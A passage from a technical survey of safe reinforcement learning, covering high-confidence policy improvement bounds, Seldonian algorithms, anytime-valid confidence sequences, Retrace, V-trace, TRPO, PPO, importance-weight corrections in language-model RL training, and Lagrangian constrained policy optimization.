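The bound exceeds 0.503 at about 9,400 records, so 10,000 are barely enough to show that the target policy is better, even though its value is 50% higher. Samples also vary, and the bound exceeds 0.503 only if the 10,000 records include at least 99 B records, which happens about 55% of the time.

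Even with clipping, the highest bound from 1,000 records is 0.04, reached at $c = 1$, the smallest value the method allows. This is far below 0.503 because nearly all the evidence for the target policy is in the B records, and the sample has only ten of them.

### One candidate, one test

A learning algorithm may compare thousands of policies, and testing them all on the same data invalidates the guarantee. If two bad policies each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%. With twenty such policies, the chance is 64% if the errors are independent and can be higher if they are not.

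One remedy is to divide $\delta$ among the candidates. With twenty candidates, each test gets an error rate of 0.25%, and the two-action problem needs about 17,000 records instead of 9,400. This doesn't work for a search over continuous policy parameters, where the number of candidates has no limit.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the second 2015 paper, instead holds out data for testing. Thomas and colleagues use one fifth of the runs to search for a single candidate policy. The algorithm then uses the other four fifths to compute a lower bound on the candidate's value. It returns the candidate if this bound is at least as high as the baseline's value. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in use. Because the algorithm chooses the candidate before using the test data, the chance of returning a policy worse than the baseline is at most $\delta$.

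"No Solution Found" may only mean that there is too little data. A user with 1,000 records of the two-action problem would usually get this answer even though a much better policy exists. Because the search and the choice of $c$ each use a separate share of the data, the user would need about 13,200 records to leave 10,000 for the final bound.

For each policy, the search uses the training runs to predict the bound that the test runs will give. Among the policies predicted to pass the test, it chooses the one with the highest weighted importance sampling estimate. With few runs, the search tends to overfit, choosing a policy that looks good on the training data but fails the test. The remedy is to consider only mixtures of the old policy and a new one. If the new policy has half the weight and the old one takes an action 40% of the time, the mixture takes it between 20% and 70% of the time.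 Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and checks on the rest, sets the weight. On mountain car, this method cut the number of runs needed for a safe improvement from 900 to 400.

Thomas and colleagues also introduced Daedalus, which repeats the procedure and collects new data with each improved policy. Its guarantee applies to each round separately, so the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of rounds. The variant they tested also reused old test runs, which weakens the proof because those runs had already influenced later candidates. Even so, it wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of mountain-car trials and in none of the gridworld or advertising trials, below the permitted rate of 5%.

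### Why the t-test and the bootstrap are only "semi-safe"

A 95% bound that is almost never wrong is lower than it needs to be, so Thomas and colleagues also tried two approximate methods. Student's t-test treats the average weighted return as if it followed a normal distribution. The bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples from the data with replacement and uses the spread of their averages to set the bound. Both need far less data than the guaranteed bound. In the two-action problem, the t-test's bound passes 0.503 at about 1,950 records, about a fifth as many as the guaranteed bound needs. On mountain car, Daedalus with the bootstrap found improvements after as few as 50 runs.

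Thomas and colleagues use "semi-safe" for an algorithm whose guarantee would hold if some plausible but false assumption were true. The t-test's false assumption is that the average is exactly normal, which is only approximately true even in large samples. The bootstrap's is that resampling reproduces the variation between real data sets. To see how much this matters, they computed 95% bounds for the mean of a skewed distribution that resembles weighted returns. The guaranteed method made no errors in 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate started below 5% and rose toward it as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed around 5%. In a test with a million trials, Thomas found the bootstrap's error rate to be slightly above 5%.

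The bootstrap can make much larger errors when it uses weighted importance sampling. In the earlier case, A gives a reward of 0.8 and B gives 0.5, so the target policy is worse. If the 100 records contain no B, every resample gives an estimate of exactly 0.8. The "95% bound" is then 0.8, just above the behaviour policy's value of 0.797, and the harmful policy passes the test. Thomas's dissertation recommends a combination of this kind for approximate bounds, but only to users who can accept that the result may instead be a bound on the best behaviour policy's value when the target policy is worse.

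Bootstrapped weighted importance sampling can also miss real improvements. Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, trained policies on mountain-car data in ten rounds, each with 300 new runs, 20 for training and 280 for testing. Two of the three learning methods produced policies better than the behaviour policy, but this estimator never detected the improvement. Bounds from a learned model of the environment and from a weighted doubly robust estimator detected it by the fourth round for one of the methods. Fresh data in each round keep each test valid, but a procedure that tests until a policy passes could accept a bad policy in any round. If all ten candidates were bad and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance of accepting one would be about 40%.

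Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, also rely on a model. They estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from the data, generate new data sets of runs from that estimate, and measure how much the policy's value varies across them. This method can use fragments of runs, which ordinary importance sampling of whole runs can't, and it gave tighter intervals in most of their simulations. Their proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions and guarantees the stated confidence only as the amount of data approaches infinity, so a safety test that used these intervals would be semi-safe by the 2015 definition.

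### Seldonian algorithms

The 2015 test protects only the expected return. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues extended it to harms that the user defines. They named the framework after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. For each kind of harm, the user supplies a function $g_i$ that is positive when a solution is unacceptable, along with a tolerated error rate $\delta_i$. A Seldonian algorithm $a$, given data $D$, must then satisfy

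$$\Pr\big(g_i(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

As before, the algorithm searches for a candidate on one part of the data, tests it on the rest and may return "No Solution Found". The test now computes an upper confidence bound on each $g_i$ and passes the candidate only if every bound is at or below zero. The framework also covers classification and regression, where $g_i$ might measure the difference in a model's errors between men and women. Later work applied such tests to language models.

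The reinforcement learning example was an insulin calculator for type 1 diabetes, which the researchers tested on simulated patients. Before a meal, the calculator sets a dose from the carbohydrates in the meal and the current blood sugar, using two personal settings that the algorithm adjusts. The reward penalizes both high and low blood sugar, so a policy could raise its return by preventing many highs while causing more lows, which can be more immediately dangerous. The constraint therefore required that low blood sugar not become more common than under the existing settings. The Seldonian algorithm rarely returned settings that broke this constraint, while a comparison method without the safety test did so more often.

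Separating the constraint from the reward spares the user from having to guess how many highs are worth one low.

### Bounds valid at any stopping time

All these bounds assume that the analyst fixed the sample size in advance, but people often don't. In the Adobe study, for example, the researchers collected 3 million more runs after an unconvincing result at 2 million. Each bound is valid on its own, but adding data until a bound clears the baseline makes a false pass more likely.

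A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of bounds $L_1, L_2, \ldots$, one for each sample size, with

$$\Pr\big(L_t \le J(\pi) \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The probability now covers the whole sequence, so the analyst can check after every record and stop at any time. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, built such sequences for contextual bandits, where each record is a single decision.

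Their construction is a betting game. A skeptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the target policy's value is $v$. In its simplest form, the wealth after $t$ records is

$$K_t(v) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1 + \lambda_i (w_i r_i - v)\big),$$

where the skeptic chooses each stake $\lambda_i$ before seeing record $i$ and keeps it small enough that wealth can't become negative. If $v$ is the true value, the average of $w_i r_i - v$ is zero and the game is fair. A result known as Ville's inequality says that in a fair game the probability of wealth ever reaching $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The analyst can therefore reject any $v$ against which the skeptic's wealth has reached 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting the true value. Poor bets widen the range of values that survive, but they don't affect the guarantee.

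In the two-action example, the hospital would want to reject $v = 0.503$. The best constant stake is about 0.0083. With that stake, the skeptic loses about 0.4% of her wealth on each A record and multiplies it by 1.59 on each B record. At the true frequencies, her wealth typically reaches 20 after about 3,200 records, a third of the number the 2015 bound requires. In practice, she has to learn the best stake from the data, which takes more records.

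Karampatziakis and colleagues used the method for "gated deployment", in which the old policy collects data and the new one replaces it only when the lower bound on the difference between them rises above zero. They tested it on images of handwritten digits, where the action was a guess at the digit and the true difference in accuracy was about 0.17. At 99% confidence, the bound rose above zero after 657 records. A direct comparison that ran both policies needed only 440 records, but half of them required using the untested policy.

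This main version requires a known maximum weight, which was 100 in the test. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) removed that requirement for a broader family of sequences. It describes a trial that gives a new treatment to 1 in 5 patients, but to only 1 in 1,000 in a small high-risk group. Most weights on the new treatment are 5, so a bound that scales with the maximum of 1,000 would be needlessly wide. The paper's bounds depend on the observed variance instead. They also remain valid if the behaviour policy changes as it learns, provided that it gives a known, positive probability to every action the target policy might take.

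A reward model can also reduce the variance, as in doubly robust estimation. However, a term in the resulting estimate can be very negative when a large weight multiplies an overprediction, and the betting proof requires a lower limit on each term. Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore cap the model's prediction at $k/w$, where $w$ is the record's weight and $k$ is a constant, so that no term is below $-k$. The estimate stays unbiased because they cap the prediction wherever it appears in the formula. A larger $k$ makes better use of a good model in large samples but loosens the bound in small ones.

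With several candidate policies, the analyst also has to correct for how many there are. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) divides the error rate equally among a fixed list of policies and drops a policy once its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound. The probability that this ever drops the best policy is at most $\delta$. In simulations where the best policy's lead was 25% larger than planners had assumed, early stopping cut the planned sample by about 20%.

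Molitor also reanalysed an experiment on misinformation with 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria. The method found enough evidence against the two weakest of the eight interventions to drop them after about 1,000 users. Three were still in contention at the end, so even the full sample wasn't enough to identify a single best one.

### The 2015 bound in transit control

*Hi-CoLA* (Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the bound as a training target for a policy that decides when a bus should leave its fixed route to pick up passengers on request. The method starts with recorded runs from an existing policy, creates many slightly altered policies, and computes each one's 90% lower bound from those runs. A neural network then learns to predict the bound from a policy's parameters. Training adjusts the policy to raise the predicted bound and stops when the policy has moved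 too far from the one that produced the data. The network is useful because clipped runs don't show how to change the policy, and because computing the exact bound at every step would be slow.

On a simulated route with nine stops, the existing policy served an average of 57.1 passengers per hour in the worst 5% of outcomes, compared with 57.5 for Daedalus and 63.5 for Hi-CoLA. Conservative Q-learning, an offline method without a safety test, scored 62.0. When the starting policy made detours at random, Hi-CoLA still reached 63.4, but conservative Q-learning fell to 55.7. Performance also rose steadily in a detailed traffic simulation of a Chicago bus route.

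The 2015 theorem doesn't support Kang and colleagues' description of the resulting policies as certified at the chosen confidence level. The theorem applies to a policy chosen without the data used to compute the bound, whereas Hi-CoLA uses those same data to search for a policy with a high bound. The bound also omits error from the network's predictions. The paper doesn't describe testing the final policy on held-out runs, the step that gave the 2015 algorithm its guarantee. The results are good evidence that the bound is a useful training target, at least in simulation. An operator who wanted a 90% guarantee would still need to set runs aside and test the final policy on them.

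### What the guarantee assumes

The 2015 guarantee requires exact probabilities for the recorded actions. In the two-action example, suppose the log records the probability of B as 0.8% when it is really 1%. Every B weight is then 25% too large, and the average estimate rises from 0.77 to 0.95. With more data, the lower bound approaches this inflated average and eventually exceeds the true value. Radi and colleagues had to estimate these probabilities from the data, which is another reason their bounds are approximate.

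The runs must also be independent. If 10,000 records consisted of ten identical records from each of 1,000 patients, they would contain only as much information as 1,000 records. The formula would give a bound of 0.514 when the correct one is −0.47. The confidence sequences of Waudby-Smith and colleagues partly relax this requirement by allowing the mix of cases to drift over time, as long as past actions don't affect later cases.

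The guarantee assumes that the environment stays the same after the records end. Thomas and colleagues note that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day because users' behaviour changes, and that such changes make the stated confidence only approximate. Hospital and court records can break all three assumptions.

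## Clipped weights inside the training loop (from 2016)

The bounds in the previous section are for evaluating a finished policy, but clipped weights are also useful during training. Training often uses actions that a different policy chose, such as an older copy of the one being trained, and a few very large importance weights can ruin an update. In this section, "safe" has the technical sense that learning stays stable, and none of the methods limits harmful behaviour.

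### Retrace

Many learning programs keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy afterwards. Each recorded step provides a check on these estimates, called the temporal difference:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_{t+1})\,Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t).$$

This is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the estimate for the action taken. Retrace, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2016, moves the estimate for the first action of a recorded sequence a small step in the direction of

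$$\Delta Q(s_0,a_0) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \left(\prod_{k=1}^{t} c_k\right)\delta_t, \qquad c_k = \lambda \min\left(1, \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{b(a_k \mid s_k)}\right).$$

The trace coefficients $c_k$ control how much a temporal difference at step $t$ affects the estimate for step 0, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. No coefficient exceeds 1, so their product can't exceed 1 either. In the earlier example from Precup and colleagues, a run that took the first action 50 times had a weight of about 16 billion. With $\lambda = 1$, Retrace gives that run a product of exactly 1.

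Clipping the trace coefficients does not change what Retrace converges to, whereas clipping the weights of whole returns biases the estimate. When $Q$ is correct, the temporal difference averages zero after every state and action, so the weighted sum of temporal differences also averages zero, whatever the coefficients are. Munos and colleagues proved that if each coefficient lies between 0 and the unclipped ratio, applying the expected update to every state and action shrinks the largest error in $Q$ to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. This holds for any behaviour and target policies.

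The clipped ratio improves on two older choices of coefficient. Setting $c_k = \lambda$ ignores the difference between the policies, and the proof of convergence then requires $\lambda < (1-\gamma)/(\gamma\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest total difference between their action probabilities in any state. If the two policies from the two-action example applied at every step of a long problem, they would differ by 0.89 on each action, so $\varepsilon$ would be 1.78. With a discount factor of 0.99, the proof would then require $\lambda$ to be below 0.006. Tree backup sets $c_k = \lambda\pi(a_k \mid s_k)$, which converges for any policies but reduces the influence of later rewards even when the data come from the target policy itself. If both policies choose evenly between two actions, tree backup halves that influence at every step, while Retrace keeps it in full.

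Clipping slows learning when the policies differ. According to the convergence formula, with a discount factor of 0.99 and $\lambda = 1$, cutting the largest error tenfold takes about 70 applications of the update for the two policies of Precup and colleagues. It takes about 204 for the policies in the two-action example, which hardly overlap. An update that uses only the first temporal difference needs about 229.

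The proof that Retrace finds the best policy from sampled runs also assumes finitely many states and actions, a separate estimate for each state-action pair, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, target policies that gradually come to choose the action with the highest estimate, and a technical relation between the two policies. It also requires every action in every state to occur infinitely often, which in a dosing problem would include lethal doses.

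Neural networks don't meet these conditions because they use the same parameters for all states. Munos and colleagues nevertheless tested Retrace with a network on 60 Atari games, replaying short sequences from a memory of past play. Retrace scored highest on 30 games, and tree backup scored highest on 15. Early in training, both did far better than Q-learning, whose updates use only one step of experience.

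### V-trace and the policy it evaluates

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, described a system in which many programs act with slightly outdated copies of a policy while a central learner updates it. Their correction, V-trace, needs only one estimate per state, $V(s)$, instead of one per action. With $w_t$ for the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at step $t$, the learner moves $V(s_0)$ towards

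$$v_0 = V(s_0) + \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \left(\prod_{k=0}^{t-1} \min(\bar c, w_k)\right)\min(\bar\rho, w_t)\,\big(r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big).$$

The cap $\bar c$ affects only the speed of learning, as in Retrace. The cap $\bar\rho$ changes the answer. A state's value is an average over actions, and capping an action's weight reduces its share of that average. V-trace therefore converges to the value of a different policy,

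$$\pi_{\bar\rho}(a \mid s) = \frac{\min\big(\bar\rho\, b(a \mid s),\, \pi(a \mid s)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \min\big(\bar\rho\, b(a' \mid s),\, \pi(a' \mid s)\big)}.$$

In the two-action problem, the target policy picks B 90% of the time and the behaviour policy picks it 1% of the time. Capping the weights at 1 leaves A with 0.1 and B with 0.01, so V-trace evaluates a policy that picks B 0.01/0.11 of the time, or about 9%.

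| Policy evaluated | Probability of B | Value if A pays 0.5 and B pays 0.8 | Value if A pays 0.8 and B pays 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 1% | 0.503 | 0.797 |
| V-trace, cap of 1 | 9% | 0.527 | 0.773 |
| V-trace, cap of 10 | 50% | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Target policy (cap of 90 or more) | 90% | 0.770 | 0.530 |

The V-trace values in the last column are too high because V-trace, like weighted importance sampling, is biased towards the behaviour policy. More data shrinks the bias of weighted importance sampling but not that of V-trace, which converges to 0.773 with a cap of 1.

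This bias matters less inside a training loop, because the copies of the policy that collect data are only a few updates behind and most ratios are close to 1. Espeholt and colleagues tried caps of 1, 10 and 100 and found that 1, the most biased, worked best. They also compared V-trace with three alternatives on five tasks in a 3D game world, averaging the best three of 24 parameter settings. V-trace had the highest score on three tasks. It had the highest score on four when half of each training batch came from a store of older data, which widened the gap between the policies. On a laser-tag task with older data, V-trace scored 34.5, a cruder correction that weights only the policy update scored 26.4, and no correction scored 2.8. The cruder correction scored higher than V-trace on a maze task, 54.7 to 47.1.

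### How large a step is safe?

An algorithm that updates its policy repeatedly also needs a measure of how far the policy can change before the data become unreliable for judging it. The data show how good each action is in the states that the old policy visits, but a new policy will visit other states, where its choices may be bad.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, answered this with conservative policy iteration. Their algorithm finds a policy $\pi'$ that looks better than the current policy $\pi$, but only mixes a little of it in:

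$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a \mid s).$$

The advantage of an action is the expected return from taking it minus the expected return from following the current policy. Let $\bar A$ be the average advantage of the actions $\pi'$ picks, over the states that $\pi$ visits, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest absolute value of its expected advantage in any state. With values multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so that they stay in the same range as a single reward, the bound is

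$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\bar A - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

The first term is the gain if the visited states stayed the same, and the second is a penalty for the change in those states. For small $\alpha$, the total gain grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the total penalty in proportion to $\alpha^2$, because only runs with two or more departures from the old policy cause any error. A small enough step therefore improves the policy whenever $\bar A$ is positive.

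The guaranteed steps are very small. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, Kakade and Langford's step size is $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\bar A/(4R)$, which guarantees a gain of at least $\bar A^2/(8R)$. With $R = 1$, a discount factor of 0.9 and an average advantage of 0.1, the new policy follows $\pi'$ in one decision out of 400, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their guarantee also requires restarting the process in states drawn from a chosen distribution, which is possible in a simulator but not in a hospital. The guaranteed improvement is in the average value from those restart states, which may differ from the states where real runs begin.

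Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound from mixtures to any pair of policies. They measured the change in a policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.01 when a 50–50 choice becomes 57–43. In terms of ordinary discounted values,

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

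Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action, and $L$ is the new policy's predicted value if it visited the same states as the old one. The right-hand side equals $J(\pi_{\text{old}})$ when the policy doesn't change, so any policy that raises it above that value must be an improvement. An algorithm that maximized the right-hand side exactly in every round would never make the policy worse.

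TRPO, the algorithm used in practice, differs from the theory in three ways. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, because the theoretical penalty would make the steps too small. It limits the average divergence over visited states instead of the maximum over all states. It also uses estimated advantages, and the 2015 theorem does not account for errors in those estimates.

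The penalty is large. If the discount factor is 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the largest advantage is 1, the divergence is multiplied by 39,600. In their robot experiments, Schulman and colleagues limited the divergence to 0.01. Even if it stayed below 0.01 in every state, the penalty could reach 396. No policy's value can exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing at that step size. Keeping the penalty below 1 would allow an update to move a 50–50 choice only to about 50.35–49.65.

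*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later partly justified the average limit by proving that it bounds how far performance can fall in one update. The bound depends on the size of the limit, and it doesn't guarantee an improvement.

In practice TRPO usually improved steadily. It learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, while an older method with a fixed penalty never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. The evidence for its reliability is experimental. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) noted that conservative policy iteration still had no version for approximate value functions that kept its guarantee at every step.

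### PPO: clipping in place of a limit

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, replaces TRPO's constraint with a clipped ratio, which makes it much easier to program. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximizing

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(w_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(w_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],$$

where $w_t$ is the action's importance weight, with the old policy as the behaviour policy, and $\hat A_t$ is its estimated advantage. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action with an advantage of 1 contributes at most 1.2, however much more likely the new policy makes it. For an action with an advantage of −1, cutting its probability by more than 20% earns nothing extra, but raising its probability costs the full amount.

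Schulman and his co-authors describe PPO's clipped objective as a pessimistic bound. It is a lower bound on the unclipped objective but not on the policy's value, because the unclipped objective does not account for the change in visited states and PPO has no penalty term to compensate.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" found that clipping helped in tests on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy much worse than random.

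Yet clipping doesn't keep the ratios within the clipping range. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) found ratios above 4 on almost all its tasks, against an intended maximum of 1.2. The paper explains that once a ratio leaves the range, its own sample stops pushing it further out, but nothing pulls it back. Updates from other samples can still push it further because all samples share the same network.

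Keeping the ratio within the clipping range doesn't limit the KL divergence. Suppose the old policy gives three actions a probability of 1/3 each, and the recorded data contain only the first action. A new policy with probabilities of 1/3, 2/3 and 0 has a ratio of exactly 1 on the recorded action, but its KL divergence from the old policy is infinite. Wang et al. proposed a version that uses the divergence to decide when to clip and actively pulls the policy back, and they report better performance and faster learning.

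Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, questioned whether clipping explained PPO's success at all. They listed nine details in the standard code that the PPO paper left out or barely mentioned, such as rescaling rewards and shrinking the learning rate over time. These details accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. In well-tuned runs the average KL divergence stayed small, but its pattern over training changed when they removed the details and kept the same clipping. One of the nine details is a cap on rewards, usually at 5 or 10 in either direction, so the policy receives the same penalty for all failures beyond the cap, however severe.

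PPO also resets the limit on the ratio every round, relative to the latest policy. A harmful action whose probability rose by the permitted 20% each round would go from 0.1% to about 85% in 37 rounds. If harmful actions earn reward, PPO will gradually learn them. Preventing this requires a separate penalty or constraint, as in later work on harmful output from language models.

### Mismatched copies in language-model training

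In reinforcement learning for language models, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and a run is a whole response. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same 2015 bound for this setting, with the model that generated the text as the behaviour policy.

That model is rarely identical to the one in training. It may be a few updates older. Developers also use one program to generate text and another to compute updates, because this is faster. *Beyond Precision* (2026) explains that computer arithmetic rounds its results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The two programs therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even when they use the same parameters.

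Small differences add up over a long response. If the two probabilities differ by about 1% at each of 10,000 tokens, independently and in random directions, the weight for the whole response will typically be off by a factor of about 2.7. Truncated importance sampling caps the weights, as V-trace does. Masked importance sampling drops tokens or responses with extreme weights, much as Bottou and colleagues did with their advertising records.

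Several algorithms from 2025 differ mainly in what they clip. PPO drops a token from the update once its ratio passes the limit. CISPO, from MiniMax, caps the token's weight but keeps its contribution, which is close to the V-trace policy update. GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, clips the geometric mean of the ratios over a response, so one odd token matters less. Tapered off-policy REINFORCE leaves successful responses unweighted and caps the weights of failed ones at 1, so training doesn't push ever harder against responses the model has already become unlikely to give.

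Researchers disagree about how well such corrections work. In the experiments in *Beyond Precision*, truncation and masking sometimes delayed training collapse without preventing it. The paper recommends changing the learning rate schedule instead, and treats the mismatch as a problem of optimization as well as numerical precision.

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the effect of mismatch by building VeXact, a system with no mismatch between generation and training. Comparisons with VeXact showed that mismatch alone can destabilize training in a wide range of setups. Recomputing the old probabilities with the training program, a common remedy, did not fully remove the effect. Carefully chosen combinations of existing corrections came close to VeXact's performance, so the failures in *Beyond Precision* may partly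 result from how developers configure the corrections.

A single cap may also not suit every token. If the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.9, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so a cap of 2 never affects that token, however much the programs disagree. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the mismatch looks more uniform when measured as a shift in log-odds, the logarithm of a token's probability divided by the combined probability of all other tokens. Its method, calibrated importance sampling, caps that shift. If the cap lets the odds at most double, the largest permitted ratio is about 1.98 for a token with a probability of 0.01, 1.33 at 0.5 and 1.005 at 0.99.

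The paper tested this on three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. These models had an especially long tail of large upward shifts. Calibrated importance sampling had the highest average over five benchmarks among the methods compared, and it distorted the weights of improbable tokens less than ordinary truncation did. Accuracy on held-out problems fell when downward shifts were also limited.

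## Limiting average harm during training (from 2017)

A limit on cost can keep a policy from learning harmful actions just because they earn reward. The standard reference for such problems is Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. With $c(s_t,a_t)$ for the cost of a step, the goal is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d,$$

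where $d$ is the cost limit. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. Linear programming solves small problems exactly if the transition probabilities are known. Robots with neural-network policies need approximate methods, and the main ones date from 2017 onwards.

The obvious alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, but the right penalty is hard to guess. *Constrained Policy Optimization* tested this with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred costs for leaving a safe zone. The robot incurred very high costs when the penalty was 1 per unit of cost, and it never learned to earn any reward when the penalty was 5.

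### An adjustable price on cost

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the constrained approach with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well, reckless driving may be profitable. The designer can instead choose an acceptable collision rate and raise the fine until the car meets it.

The Lagrangian method automates this. It gives cost a price $\lambda \ge 0$, known as the Lagrange multiplier, and looks for the policy and price that solve

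$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_\pi \; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

In each round, the program runs the current policy and measures its average cost. It then updates the price by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The price rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. Finally, the program improves the policy with any ordinary algorithm, such as PPO, treating reward minus $\lambda$ times cost as the reward. Safe RLHF later applied the same idea to language models.

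### Why the cost overshoots

The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty on cost, responds to the accumulated excess, so it always lags behind the cost. Suppose the limit is 25 and a multiplier of 1 would hold the cost steady. The cost starts at 25 and the multiplier at zero. In each round, training changes the cost by 4 × (1 − multiplier), and the multiplier then changes by 0.04 × (cost − 25).

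| Round | Price | Cost | Cost with a proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 35.2 | 30.0 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| 12 | 0.68 | 14.9 | 24.4 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 26.6 | 24.9 |

By round 8 the cost is back under the limit, but the penalty weight is nearly twice what it should be, so the cost keeps falling. By round 16 the penalty weight is close to zero and the cost is over the limit again.

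Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this pattern from control engineering. The standard update is integral control, which reacts only to the running sum of past errors. They added the other two parts of a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D \max(0,\, J_C - J_C^{\text{prev}})\big), \qquad \Delta = J_C - d.$$

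Here $I$ is the running sum of $\Delta$, with a floor of zero. The proportional term raises the Lagrange multiplier as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and removes the increase as soon as the excess is gone. Adding this term with $K_P = 0.1$ lowers the peak cost from 35.2 to 30.9, after which the cost settles (last column of the table). The derivative term raises the multiplier whenever the cost is climbing, so it can act before the cost reaches the limit.

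In tests on simulated robots, the proportional term damped most of the oscillations. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed them, but the Lagrange multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. Stooke and colleagues found that the proportional term reduced violations in all four environments tested over a wide range of $K_I$, which makes the method easier to tune.

### Constrained policy optimization

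The algorithm in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, known as CPO, calculates a new price at every update instead of adjusting the old one. It builds on TRPO, which limits the average KL divergence between successive policies. CPO chooses the policy $\pi$ with the highest average advantage, over the states that the current policy $\pi_k$ visits, subject to

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

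$A_C$ is the cost advantage, the extra cost expected from taking an action instead of following the current policy. The left side of the first condition predicts the new policy's cost as if it visited the same states as the old one. This approximation gets worse as the policies move apart. The second condition defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough for the prediction to be useful.

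If an update meets both conditions exactly, the new policy's cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, in any state, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_C = 1$, the permitted excess is 1,400. If no step can cost more than 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case. Keeping the excess below 1 would require $\varepsilon_C$ to be about 0.0007 or less.

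The practical algorithm makes a further approximation by treating the reward and cost as linear in the network's parameters. It solves this simplified problem, then shortens the step until the sampled estimates meet the conditions. If no step in the trust region would bring the cost back under the limit, CPO takes a step chosen only to reduce the cost. Most of the 2017 experiments also included a safety margin, in which a learned model predicted the chance of soon entering an unsafe state and CPO added that chance to the cost.

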